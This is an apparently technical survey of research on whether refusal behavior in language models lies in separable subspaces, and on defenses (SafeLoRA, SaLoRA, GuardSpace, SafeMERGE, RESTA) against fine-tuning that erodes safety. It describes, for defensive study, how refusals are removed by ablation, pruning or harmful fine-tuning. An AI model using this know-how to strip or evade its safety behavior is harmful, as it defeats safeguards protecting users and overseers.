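Mode subspace overlap compares the directions with the most energy, and the directions that control refusal may have very little. Suppose activations have three numbers. Two harmful prompts produce (10, 5, 1) and (10, −5, 1), and two harmless ones produce (10, 5, −1) and (10, −5, −1). Each pair spans a plane. The planes share the direction (0, 1, 0), and their other directions, (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), have a cosine of 99/101. The overlap is therefore

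(1² + (99/101)²) / 2 ≈ 0.98

out of a possible 1. Yet the third number separates the prompts perfectly, with less than 1% of the energy. A difference of means finds it immediately, because the common parts cancel and leave (0, 0, 2).

The fourth experiment shows that harmful and harmless prompts share their dominant directions, but it can't rule out a small direction that separates them. Methods that analyze differences, such as the one Pan and colleagues used, find directions that control refusal.

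Overlap also doesn't depend on an update's sign. Ponkshe and colleagues compare harmful updates with the reversed alignment update, but reversing an update doesn't change the subspace it spans. Two updates could therefore overlap completely even if one made refusals more likely and the other made them less likely.

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap predicts effects on behavior. For each of five categories of refusal, such as copyright violations or sexual content, they found a two-dimensional subspace by comparing activations on paired prompts. One prompt told the model to comply and the other told it to follow safety policies. They then removed one category's subspace and measured the change in the model's preference for the answer "REFUSE" over "COMPLY". In Llama-3-8B, the average change in log-probability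 was 4.06 for the category itself and 3.71 for the other four. Removing random subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller across three models.

The five subspaces initially overlapped largely because each contained the same general decision to refuse or comply. After Sharma and colleagues removed the two directions most closely tied to that decision, the average overlap was 0.67 in Llama-3-8B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B. This remaining overlap poorly predicted the side effects of removing a subspace. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, and some with low overlap interacted strongly. Side effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace lay close to the decision directions.

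The size of these side effects is partly due to the experiment's design, because the subspaces the researchers removed still contained the decision directions. All five categories are also kinds of refusal, so the experiment shows that refusals share directions with one another, which is much less surprising than if they shared them with mathematics. But the experiment does undermine the inference from "these subspaces overlap" to "these behaviors can't be changed separately".

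### Other candidate subspaces

In an appendix on steering, Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a few directions can control refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger claim that a small, stable subspace encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting usefulness. They think defenses such as SafeLoRA and SaLoRA depend on this claim, but that requirement seems too strict. A projection defense can work with a subspace that other behaviors also use, as long as the subspace contains what refusals need and the model can learn the new task some other way.

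The researchers acknowledge that they studied only linear subspaces, and only open models with public base and aligned versions. Their weight experiments also define the subspace by the largest changes during post-training or safety tuning, while other work defines it differently. Springer and colleagues use the leading Fisher eigenvectors. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses the gradients of safety examples, and finds that a single refusal example comes close to spanning their low-rank subspace. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* splits the weights into safety-relevant and irrelevant parts with a singular value decomposition that takes the activations into account. Subspaces defined in these ways might be easier to separate from general learning, or just as hard.

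*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a search for the safety subspace might fail. If activations mix many features, identifying the subspace directly leaves a minimum error that can't be removed, whereas a sparse autoencoder can make the error as small as desired. However, the proof assumes that a fixed set of safety features exists, which is the point in dispute.

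Model size could also matter. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) found that prompts expressing positive and negative emotions formed clearly separate clusters only in models with more than 3,000 numbers per activation. Three of the five models Ponkshe and colleagues tested have fewer. If safety behaves like emotion, it may be easier to separate in larger models.

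### Do different safety data lead to the same weights?

If safety had a location of its own, different safety datasets should all point to it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked this for several published methods, using ten datasets for each. They divided the number of components that all ten datasets selected by the number that at least one selected, so perfect agreement gives 1:

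| What the method selects | Agreement | After removing components important for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, scored by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, scored by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons (whole rows or columns) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for individual weights, different cutoffs. The researchers couldn't reproduce the published results for a fourth kind of method, which looks for a block of safety layers.

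Li and colleagues read these figures as evidence against a stable safety region, but with ten datasets the score can be low even when the selections overlap substantially. Suppose each dataset selects 100 weights, 60 shared by all ten datasets and 40 unique to that dataset. Any two datasets then agree on 60% of their choices, but the score is only 60/(60 + 400), or 0.13. If each dataset selected a random 1% of the weights, the score would be practically zero. The results for weights and neurons are therefore consistent with a core shared by all the datasets, surrounded by others that vary with the data. Li and colleagues consider a safety region with a blurred boundary possible, and they don't claim to refute the methods' practical successes.

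The last column is better evidence of entanglement. Removing the components that ordinary tasks need lowers the score, which means those components were especially common among the ones shared across all ten datasets. The most reliable part of the safety region is therefore also the part most involved in ordinary tasks.

### Changing the coordinates

One response is to accept that individual weights serve several purposes and to freeze combinations of weights instead. Suppose refusals depend on the sum of two weights, a + b, and a new task depends on their difference, a − b. Freezing a alone doesn't protect refusals, because b can still change the sum. But if training treats the sum and the difference as its two variables, it can freeze the sum and adjust the difference freely.

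Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole matrices. They record a layer's inputs while the model processes harmful requests and refusals, and find the main directions among them. They rewrite the weight matrix W in those coordinates as

W̃ = WU

where the columns of U are the directions. Then they freeze the entries of W̃ that most affect the loss on safety examples and fine-tune the rest. In a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the harm score after fine-tuning, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, was:

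- 53.8 with nothing frozen
- 34.0 with 10% of the original weights frozen
- 18.4 with 50% of the original weights frozen
- 14.7 with 10% frozen in the new coordinates

This is a good answer to the problem of selecting individual weights, but only a partial answer to Ponkshe and colleagues, who had already looked at directions that combine many weights. However, they took their directions from the largest weight changes, whereas Kim and colleagues take theirs from the inputs that refusals produce. The result suggests that the alignment subspace was a poor candidate and that a more carefully chosen subspace can do better.

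### Why refusal is easier to delete than to protect

Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals by ablation, and Wei and colleagues did so by pruning, both with little effect on other abilities. These results suggest that safety is separable, but they don't rule out entanglement, because a behavior can depend on a few directions that other behaviors also use.

Suppose a model refuses when an activation's projection onto s = (0.8, 0.6) is above 0.7, and a general skill uses only the first coordinate. A harmful prompt produces the activation (0.8, 0.6), whose projection onto s is 1, so the model refuses. Deleting the second coordinate lowers the projection to 0.64, which stops the refusal without affecting the skill. Wei and colleagues' most selective edits, which spare whatever ordinary tasks use, work similarly.

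Now suppose fine-tuning improves the skill by shifting the first coordinate by −0.5. The activation becomes (0.3, 0.6), the amount along s falls to 0.6, and the refusal stops again. To prevent this, a defense has to block the part of the shift that lies along s:

(−0.5, 0) + 0.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.18, 0.24)

The refusal survives, but the first coordinate moves by 0.18 instead of 0.5, so the defense has blocked 64% of the change needed to learn the skill. That share is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions (0.8² = 0.64). At a cosine of 0.1, the defense would block 1%.

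Ablation can delete a behavior by removing only the part of its subspace that other behaviors don't share, but protecting the behavior requires preserving the shared part too. Successful ablation is therefore weak evidence of how much a defense would limit general learning.

### Measuring the price

Projection defenses are still possible when safety and general learning are entangled, but they may reduce task performance. The squared cosine is closer to a worst-case estimate of that loss than a forecast, since a model with billions of weights can often learn a task in more than one way.

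Some methods preserve or restore safety with little measured loss in task performance. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that points back towards what an earlier, larger phase of training had produced. Blocking movement along this direction during fine-tuning on harmless data lowered harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. The paper doesn't present this as the only safety direction. Bach et al. (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, repair models after fine-tuning by raising the loss on harmful inputs, and report fewer harmful answers with usefulness unchanged or improved. Both results are evidence against the view that gains in safety always require a proportional loss in task performance, although neither shows that safety has its own separate subspace.

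Subspace methods can also protect general ability from safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this with a subspace built from gradients on tasks such as reasoning and coding. It recomputes the subspace at regular intervals because the important directions can shift during training. A measurement of the trade-off between safety and general learning taken at the start of training may therefore be out of date by the end.

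How much a defense impairs learning will also depend on the task. Seth and colleagues found that training on general instructions weakened refusals far more than training on mathematics did, which suggests that learning to follow instructions interferes more with the directions refusals depend on. A defense that barely impairs learning on grade-school mathematics, the usual test in this literature, could impair it much more when training a general assistant.

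## Does projecting a finished LoRA update restore safety?

The easiest way to try a projection defense is to leave training unchanged and edit the LoRA update afterwards. SafeLoRA, the best-known method of this kind, often makes a fine-tuned model safer, though it has also made some models less safe. The main tests don't show whether its benefits come from the subspace it uses or from making the update smaller.

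### How SafeLoRA works

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assume that the difference between a model's aligned and base weights contains the directions that matter for safety. Their method needs no data and no further training. For each weight matrix with a LoRA update ΔW, it has four steps:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights: V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
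3. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave ΔW as it is.

Hsu and colleagues interpret a low cosine as a sign that the update has strayed from the alignment directions, and they suspect that this is why fine-tuning weakens safety. SafeLoRA therefore keeps the part of the update inside its subspace, whereas *RefusalGuard* discourages movement inside its own. SafeLoRA's choice is slightly odd, because if post-training put safety into these directions, one might expect further changes along them to be the dangerous ones.

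### C is not a projection

A true projection leaves anything already inside the subspace unchanged, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. C doesn't have this property. Let V = diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then VVᵀ = diag(9, 1) and ‖V‖ = √10 ≈ 3.16, so

C ≈ diag(2.85, 0.32)

C nearly triples an update's component along the first output direction and removes about two thirds of its component along the second. Applying C twice gives diag(8.1, 0.1), which differs from C.

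In general, C multiplies the part of an update along V's output direction uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the matching singular value. If post-training had changed the weights a hundred times less, V would be diag(0.03, 0.01) and C would be about diag(0.028, 0.003), which removes at least 97% of any update. C shrinks updates in every direction whenever V's largest singular value is below 1. SafeLoRA can therefore remove nearly all of an update just because post-training changed the weights very little.

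Hsu and colleagues present C as a faster approximation of an exact projection:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

But the attention matrices they edited in Llama-2-7B are square. If a square V is invertible, Ĉ is the identity matrix and changes nothing; otherwise, VᵀV isn't invertible either, and the formula is undefined. Yet they report that the exact version lowered a harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, while C lowered it to 1.06. An exact projection can't have produced that drop. It may have come from rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix. A projection that removes part of the update would have to keep only V's leading directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues did.

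The threshold test has a related problem. If C were a true projection, the cosine would be the square root of the share of the update's energy inside the subspace, but C isn't one. In the example, an update that writes only to the second output direction has a cosine of 1 because C only rescales it, even though post-training changed that direction least.

A worse case is ΔW = −V, which undoes post-training by turning the aligned weights back into the base weights. Its cosine is 0.96, so it would pass at the thresholds researchers normally use. An exact projection would also keep it, because a subspace that contains V also contains −V. Real updates mix many directions and are unlikely to be this extreme, but a high cosine doesn't show that an update is safe.

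### The original results

Hsu and colleagues tested SafeLoRA mainly on models trained with some harmful examples. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Model and training data | Measure | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | ASR | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| | Answer quality (1–10) | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
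| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | ASR | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| | Answer quality (1–10) | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | ASR | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| | Summary score | 34.0% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, same mixture | ASR | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| | Summary score | 28.7% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemma, same mixture | ASR | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% |
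| | Summary score | 32.4% | 50.0% | 46.5% |

The first row has the most dramatic result, but it is the least informative. SafeLoRA edited every LoRA update in that model, and the result matched the original model on both measures. Deleting the update would have done the same. That outcome is fine when the training data is entirely harmful, but it isn't evidence that the subspace carries safety behavior.

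The summaries are a better test because the model had something useful to learn from them. In Llama-2, SafeLoRA edited only 7 of the 64 updates and kept nearly all of the improvement. In Llama-3, it had to edit about 35% of the updates. These results rule out that SafeLoRA just restored the original model. But it may have nearly deleted the seven updates it edited in Llama-2, and Hsu and colleagues report no run that sets those seven to zero for comparison.

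They also increased the share of harmful examples to 30% and 50%. SafeLoRA kept the ASR at about 10%, compared with 67% and 81% without it, but they edited 18 and 34 updates instead of 7. If they adjusted the number by hand, a company using the method would have trouble choosing it, since it usually won't know how much of a customer's data is harmful.

### Independent tests

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also applied SafeLoRA to the four models they had fine-tuned on benign data. For each model and each of four tasks, they tried four LoRA configurations and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. These are the results for the two larger models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions (Science10k):

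| | | Original | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Accuracy | 45.94% | 68.46% | 67.78% | 49.73% |
| | Harmful | 5.11% | 6.93% | 3.18% | 2.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | Accuracy | 48.07% | 74.07% | 69.93% | 67.73% |
| | Harmful | 5.11% | 3.62% | 6.72% | 3.29% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Accuracy | 44.43% | 76.80% | 81.58% | 70.96% |
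| | Harmful | 6.80% | 7.03% | 5.86% | 5.11% |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | Accuracy | 23.73% | 77.73% | 75.93% | 67.80% |
| | Harmful | 6.80% | 5.71% | 9.74% | 6.57% |

The choice of checkpoint can change the conclusion about SafeLoRA. For Llama on GSM8K, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint lost most of the improvement from fine-tuning, scoring less than 4 points above the original model. The most accurate checkpoint kept 97% of the improvement and still produced fewer than half as many harmful responses as LoRA.

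The last column isn't a fair comparison with LoRA, because it shows the safest of many SafeLoRA checkpoints, while the LoRA column shows the most accurate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't report the safest LoRA checkpoint, which might have been nearly as safe without any projection. It is fairer to compare the two columns that show the most accurate checkpoints. In that comparison, SafeLoRA lowered harmfulness in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task and raised it in 5, although one of the decreases and one of the increases were negligible. Accuracy fell in 11 combinations, rose in 4 and stayed the same in 1.

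SafeLoRA failed most clearly with Qwen3-8B on Science10k, where even its safest checkpoint gave more harmful responses than ordinary LoRA and was about 10 points less accurate.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested SafeLoRA on models trained in turn on code, German summaries and science questions. They applied it with τ = 0.5 only after all the training had finished, and averaged the results over three task orders. In Llama-3-8B, the ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. In Mistral-7B, the same threshold didn't lower the ASR, which was 69.6% before the edit and 72.4% after it.

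They then varied the threshold for one task order in Mistral. The ASR was 77.5% at τ = 0.1, 72.9% at 0.3, 77.5% at 0.5 and 50.4% at 1.0, compared with 52.1% for the original model. A cosine can't exceed 1, so τ = 1.0 edits all 128 updates. Editing only the ten with the lowest cosines, which is closer to what Hsu and colleagues did with Llama-2, left the average ASR at 74.7% in Mistral and 36.5% in Llama. A few layers don't seem to cause most of the damage in these models.

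Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure task performance after the edit. At τ = 1.0, the edit may have made Mistral about as safe as the original model by removing most of what it had learned in fine-tuning.

### A better update or just a smaller one?

The original Llama had an ASR of 5.8% and already refused 72.4% of those harmless prompts. Fine-tuning raised the ASR and lowered the refusal rate, and SafeLoRA reversed 55% of the rise and 53% of the fall. An edit that undid about half of the fine-tuning could have produced the same pattern, whatever subspace it used. This is a simpler explanation than the trade-off between safety and over-refusal that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe.

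The obvious control is to shrink the whole update uniformly:

W = W_aligned + cΔW

with c between 0 and 1. If SafeLoRA leaves an update at 60% of its original length, for example, the control would use c = 0.6. SafeLoRA's subspace would matter only if its model were safer at the same accuracy, or more accurate at the same level of safety. A second control would shrink only the layers that SafeLoRA edits, which would separate the choice of layers from the choice of directions.

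Neither control appears in the results of Hsu, Vishnubhotla, or Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Such a control wouldn't be hard to run, since the existing method WiSE-FT averages the original and fine-tuned weights. Seth and colleagues include WiSE-FT in their software but report no results for it in their main comparisons.

The control could be surprisingly hard to beat. In Llama-2, random trimming by Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of the added harmfulness than of the improvement in mathematics, even though it used no information about which directions carry safety behavior.

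The best evidence that SafeLoRA does more than shrink the update is probably Llama's accuracy-selected result on GSM8K, where harmfulness ended below the original model's. Shrinking alone couldn't achieve that if harmfulness rose steadily with the size of the update. But longer training sometimes lowers harmfulness, so the rise isn't steady, and only the control would show whether projection does more than shrink the update.

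### Other repairs after training

RESTA adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights:

W_repaired = W_tuned + λ(W_aligned − W_unsafe)

where W_unsafe comes from a version of the model without its safety training, and λ sets the strength. It doesn't project or shrink ΔW, but adds a second change on top. That change may cancel some of what the model learned.

SafeMERGE uses SafeLoRA's cosine only to choose layers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, first train a separate LoRA update, ΔW_safe, on harmful requests paired with safe answers. In each layer where the cosine is below the threshold, they replace the task update with a blend:

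ΔW_merged = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

They compared the three methods on GSM8K, measuring harmfulness as the share of responses to a set of harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 marked unsafe:

| | | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 73.8% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| | Harmful | 11.3% | 28.3% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
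| Qwen-2.5-7B | Accuracy | 54.6% | 77.0% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| | Harmful | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.3% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

In Qwen, RESTA removed over 90% of the improvement in mathematics but only about half of the added harmfulness. The original model is almost as good at mathematics as the model RESTA produced, and it is safer. SafeLoRA preserved accuracy in both Qwen and Llama but improved Qwen's safety much less than Llama's.

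SafeMERGE made both models less harmful than the originals while keeping their accuracy. Removing the task update entirely would only return harmfulness to the original level, so the safety examples probably account for much of the gain. Djuhera and colleagues don't include refusals of harmless prompts in their main results, and training on refusals could easily have made such refusals more common.

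They tested whether the cosine is a good way to choose layers by using Euclidean distance instead. Llama's accuracy fell to 42.1%, far below the original model's 73.8%, and its harmfulness fell only to 17.4%. The Euclidean version damaged the model so badly that it is a weak baseline. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a more useful comparison.

Safe Delta, as Kim and colleagues describe it, keeps selected components of the weight update and then compensates for any remaining safety loss. In their tests, it lowered the average ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.2% to 19.8%. Djuhera and colleagues measured 22.7% accuracy on GSM8K for the same model before any fine-tuning, so Safe Delta seems to have removed nearly everything the model had learned. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it hardly changed accuracy or ASR. Kim and colleagues were promoting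 a rival method, and a less strict setting might have kept more of the learning. But with so little of the learning apparently left, the Llama result doesn't establish whether Safe Delta selected the right components.

RESTA did better in these tests than in Djuhera's. It halved the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 10.6% and lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points, but in Gemma-2-9B it lowered accuracy by 11.9 points and the ASR by less than one point.

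The strength of a repair may explain some of these differences. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding a safety vector at a fifth of its full strength raised the rate to 72.0% and barely changed accuracy on medical questions. At full strength, the vector damaged the model so much that it became less safe. Its refusal rate fell to 13.5%, and its medical accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. SafeMERGE also raised the refusal rate to 72.0%, with medical accuracy slightly above the original model's, while RESTA raised it to 60.0% and lost about 4 points of accuracy.

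### Judges and benchmarks

Part of SafeLoRA's largest improvement in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues probably comes from errors by the judge. After Qwen3-4B learned to answer multiple-choice science questions (ARC), the judge marked 48.7% of its responses as harmful with LoRA and 5.8% with SafeLoRA. But many of the LoRA responses were single letters, which the judge tends to misclassify as harmful. An edit that restores full sentences would lower this rate even if the model remained just as likely to help with harmful requests.

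Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it can help flag incoherent answers. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have higher harmfulness scores. Another option is to rewrite the safety questions in the format of the training task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions is tested on multiple-choice safety questions.

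Even for coherent answers, judges can give conflicting results because they measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on Alpaca with both Llama Guard and a judge that detects compliance. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since a model can respond to a dangerous question without either refusing or giving harmful information. In Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs while compliance rose, so further training made the model look safer by one measure and less safe by the other.

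The choice of prompts matters as much. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful responses than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of BeaverTails prompts. Seth and colleagues found an even larger discrepancy in a copy of the same model trained on medical data, which refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Testing on only one of these sets could make a repair method look unnecessary or urgently needed, depending on the set.

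General benchmarks can also miss the harms that matter most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of its answers that justified lending decisions by sex, religion or another protected characteristic rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After a repair to the weights, the model refused 93.5% of generally harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning, yet 91.7% of its answers in the lending test still contained such justifications. The lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had only 24 prompts, and the repair may have reduced the number of such answers by only one.

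## Can training be confined to updates that leave refusals unchanged?

A developer can confine training to updates that leave a model's response to particular prompts exactly unchanged. The guarantee doesn't cover any other prompt, so only testing can show whether the model still refuses new harmful requests. GuardSpace, which builds on this idea, did very well in its own paper's tests, even with harmful examples in the training data. SaLoRA, an earlier related method, was often no safer than ordinary LoRA when other researchers tested it. Almost nobody has measured how these methods affect over-refusal.

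### Deriving the null-space constraint

Let the columns of X be the activations that enter a layer while the original model processes a set of safety prompts, with one column per token. The layer's output is WX before training and (W + ΔW)X afterwards, so the output stays the same exactly when

ΔWX = 0

Every row of ΔW must therefore be orthogonal to every column of X. The directions orthogonal to all the columns form the null space for these inputs, and an update that acts only on those directions has no effect on the safety prompts.

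To find the null space, one computes C = XXᵀ, which stays the same size however many prompts there are. For a unit vector u, the quantity uᵀCu adds up the squared amounts of all the inputs along u. It is zero only if every input is orthogonal to u. The eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero therefore span the null space. If they are the columns of a matrix Û, the projector is

Π = ÛÛᵀ

and training uses ΔWΠ in place of ΔW. Since ΠX = 0, the product ΔWΠX is zero too.

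For example, take ΔW = [2, 1; 0, 3] and a single protected input, (1, 0). Then C = [1, 0; 0, 0] and Π = [0, 0; 0, 1], which gives

ΔWΠ = [0, 1; 0, 3]

The original update would have added (2, 0) to the output for the protected input, while the projected update adds nothing. But the output for a new input of (0.9, 0.44), only 26 degrees away from the protected one, still shifts by (0.44, 1.32). That shift has length 1.39, about half the 2.6 it would have been without the projector.

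### What the constraint guarantees

Suppose the update to every trained matrix satisfies the constraint exactly at every token of the protected text. The first changed matrix receives the same inputs as before, because nothing before it has changed, so it produces the same outputs. The next changed matrix then also receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the last layer. The argument also holds for attention, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which are protected too. The model's probabilities at the protected tokens therefore don't change, however large the update is and whatever the training data contains.

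The constraint does not guarantee that a new prompt's activations stay the same. They shift by ΔWΠx, which depends on how much of x lies outside the span of the protected inputs. The constraint can also lead to larger weights. If a task needs a different output for (0.9, 0.44), training can use only the second coordinate, which then needs a larger weight than if training could use both. That larger weight also affects any unprotected harmful prompt whose second coordinate is nonzero.

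The constraint's effect also depends on which token positions X covers. If X covers only the prompt tokens, the constraint fixes the probabilities for only the first token of the answer. Later tokens also depend on the answer so far, which was never in X, so the model could begin a refusal as before and then comply.

In practice, exact zeros are also rare. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, 520 prompts of ten tokens each give 5,200 columns, which will usually span the whole space and leave no null space. One then has to treat small eigenvalues as zero. If s is the largest singular value of ΔW, the total squared change on the protected inputs is at most

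s² × (sum of the eigenvalues treated as zero)

A small eigenvalue therefore limits the damage only if the update is small enough. Refusals can also depend on a low-energy direction, and a poorly chosen threshold would let training change it.

### Inside one subspace, outside another

SafeLoRA keeps updates inside a subspace containing the directions in which post-training changed the weights, on the assumption that further movement along them is safe. Null-space methods instead keep updates outside a subspace containing the layer inputs that safety prompts produce, on the assumption that the model's response to those inputs should stay the same.

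SafeLoRA's test accepts ΔW = −V, the update that undoes post-training. The null-space projector removes the part of this update that acts on the protected input. For example, if V = diag(3, 1) and the protected input is (1, 0), it turns −V into diag(0, −1). SafeLoRA needs the base model's weights but no data, while null-space methods need safety prompts but no base model.

Like SafeLoRA, two other methods favor the part of an update that lies within the alignment subspace. AsFT adds a penalty during training on the part of each update that lies outside the alignment direction, which is the difference between aligned and base weights. *CSULoRA* (2026) edits a finished LoRA update, keeping the part that fits the alignment subspace and gradually shrinking the rest instead of deleting it. Ponkshe and colleagues' results count against the shared assumption that updates within this subspace are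 safer, since the leading alignment directions carried more harm than random ones.

### SaLoRA

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognize harmful prompts paired with safe responses. After they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, the accuracy of the same classifiers fell by more than 10% at each layer. They concluded that LoRA disables refusals by changing the activations that trigger them. The drop in accuracy shows that the activations changed, but not that this change caused the loss of refusals.

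Their method records a layer's original outputs, WX, on about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses. It finds the leading directions U of those outputs and removes them from whatever the LoRA update writes:

ΔW ← (I − UUᵀ)ΔW

SaLoRA's constraint is weaker than the null-space constraint, because ΔWX only has to be orthogonal to the main directions of the old outputs, rather than zero. Suppose a harmful prompt originally produces the output (4, 0), and training would add (2, 3). SaLoRA removes the 2 and keeps the 3, so the output becomes (4, 3). The component along the old direction is still 4, but the vector has turned by about 37 degrees. If a later step scales the vector back to its old length, it becomes (3.2, 2.4), and the component along the old direction falls from 4 to 3.2.

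Li, Si and colleagues report that SaLoRA preserves safety better than other LoRA variants, but others have had trouble confirming this. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* leaves SaLoRA out of its comparison because it did worse than every other defense tried. Kim and colleagues also found little benefit from it, as described below.

### GuardSpace

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, builds the null-space projector into the layer itself:

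W_new = W′ + BAΠ

Training changes only A and B, so every possible update satisfies the constraint to the extent that ΠX is zero. The method also initializes A and B from the 128 components of W that matter least on harmful prompts, which it finds by applying singular value decomposition to WC. W′ is the original matrix minus the initial contribution of A and B, so the model's outputs are unchanged at the start of training.

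The main tests fine-tune on 1,000 examples, of which 10% are harmful requests with harmful answers. A classifier then measures the share of harmful answers to new requests. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics:

| | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| New starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
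| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all the safety and shows no sign of reducing accuracy. Compared with LoRA, GuardSpace lowered harmful answers in Qwen-2-7B from 30.0% to 3.2% and accuracy by one point. In Gemma-2-9B, it lowered harmful answers from 50.0% to 2.8%, but fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics with or without the defense, so that result is weak evidence about whether GuardSpace reduces task accuracy.

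The researchers also varied the share of harmful training examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the share of harmful answers afterwards:

| Harmful training examples | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

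LoRA's dip at 15% suggests that single runs can vary by 20 points or more, but GuardSpace's advantage with harmful data is too consistent to be luck. The advantage also makes sense, because harmful training examples produce activations much like those of the protected prompts, so the projector blocks most of what they would teach the model. With purely harmless data, LoRA itself did little damage here, and GuardSpace was no better than AsFT.

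The guarantee covers only the prompts used to build the projector, so using more prompts should protect refusals better. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 4% to 6% with more than 220. Four different sources of prompts gave broadly similar results. One was OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to test over-refusal, so it is unclear how much the projector depends on harmful content. Building the projector from plainly harmless text would help test this. If that protected refusals nearly as well, the method would work by keeping training away from directions the model uses heavily in general, rather than by finding the ones that matter for safety.

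### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that neither a constraint on weights nor one on activations is enough alone. If a layer computes y = f(Wh), small changes in W and h alter the output by approximately

Δy ≈ f′(Wh) ⊙ (WΔh + ΔWh)

where f′ is the slope of f and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A method that keeps ΔW small can still fail if the input h changes. A method that keeps h fixed on some reference prompts can still fail on new ones, because nothing limits ΔW there.

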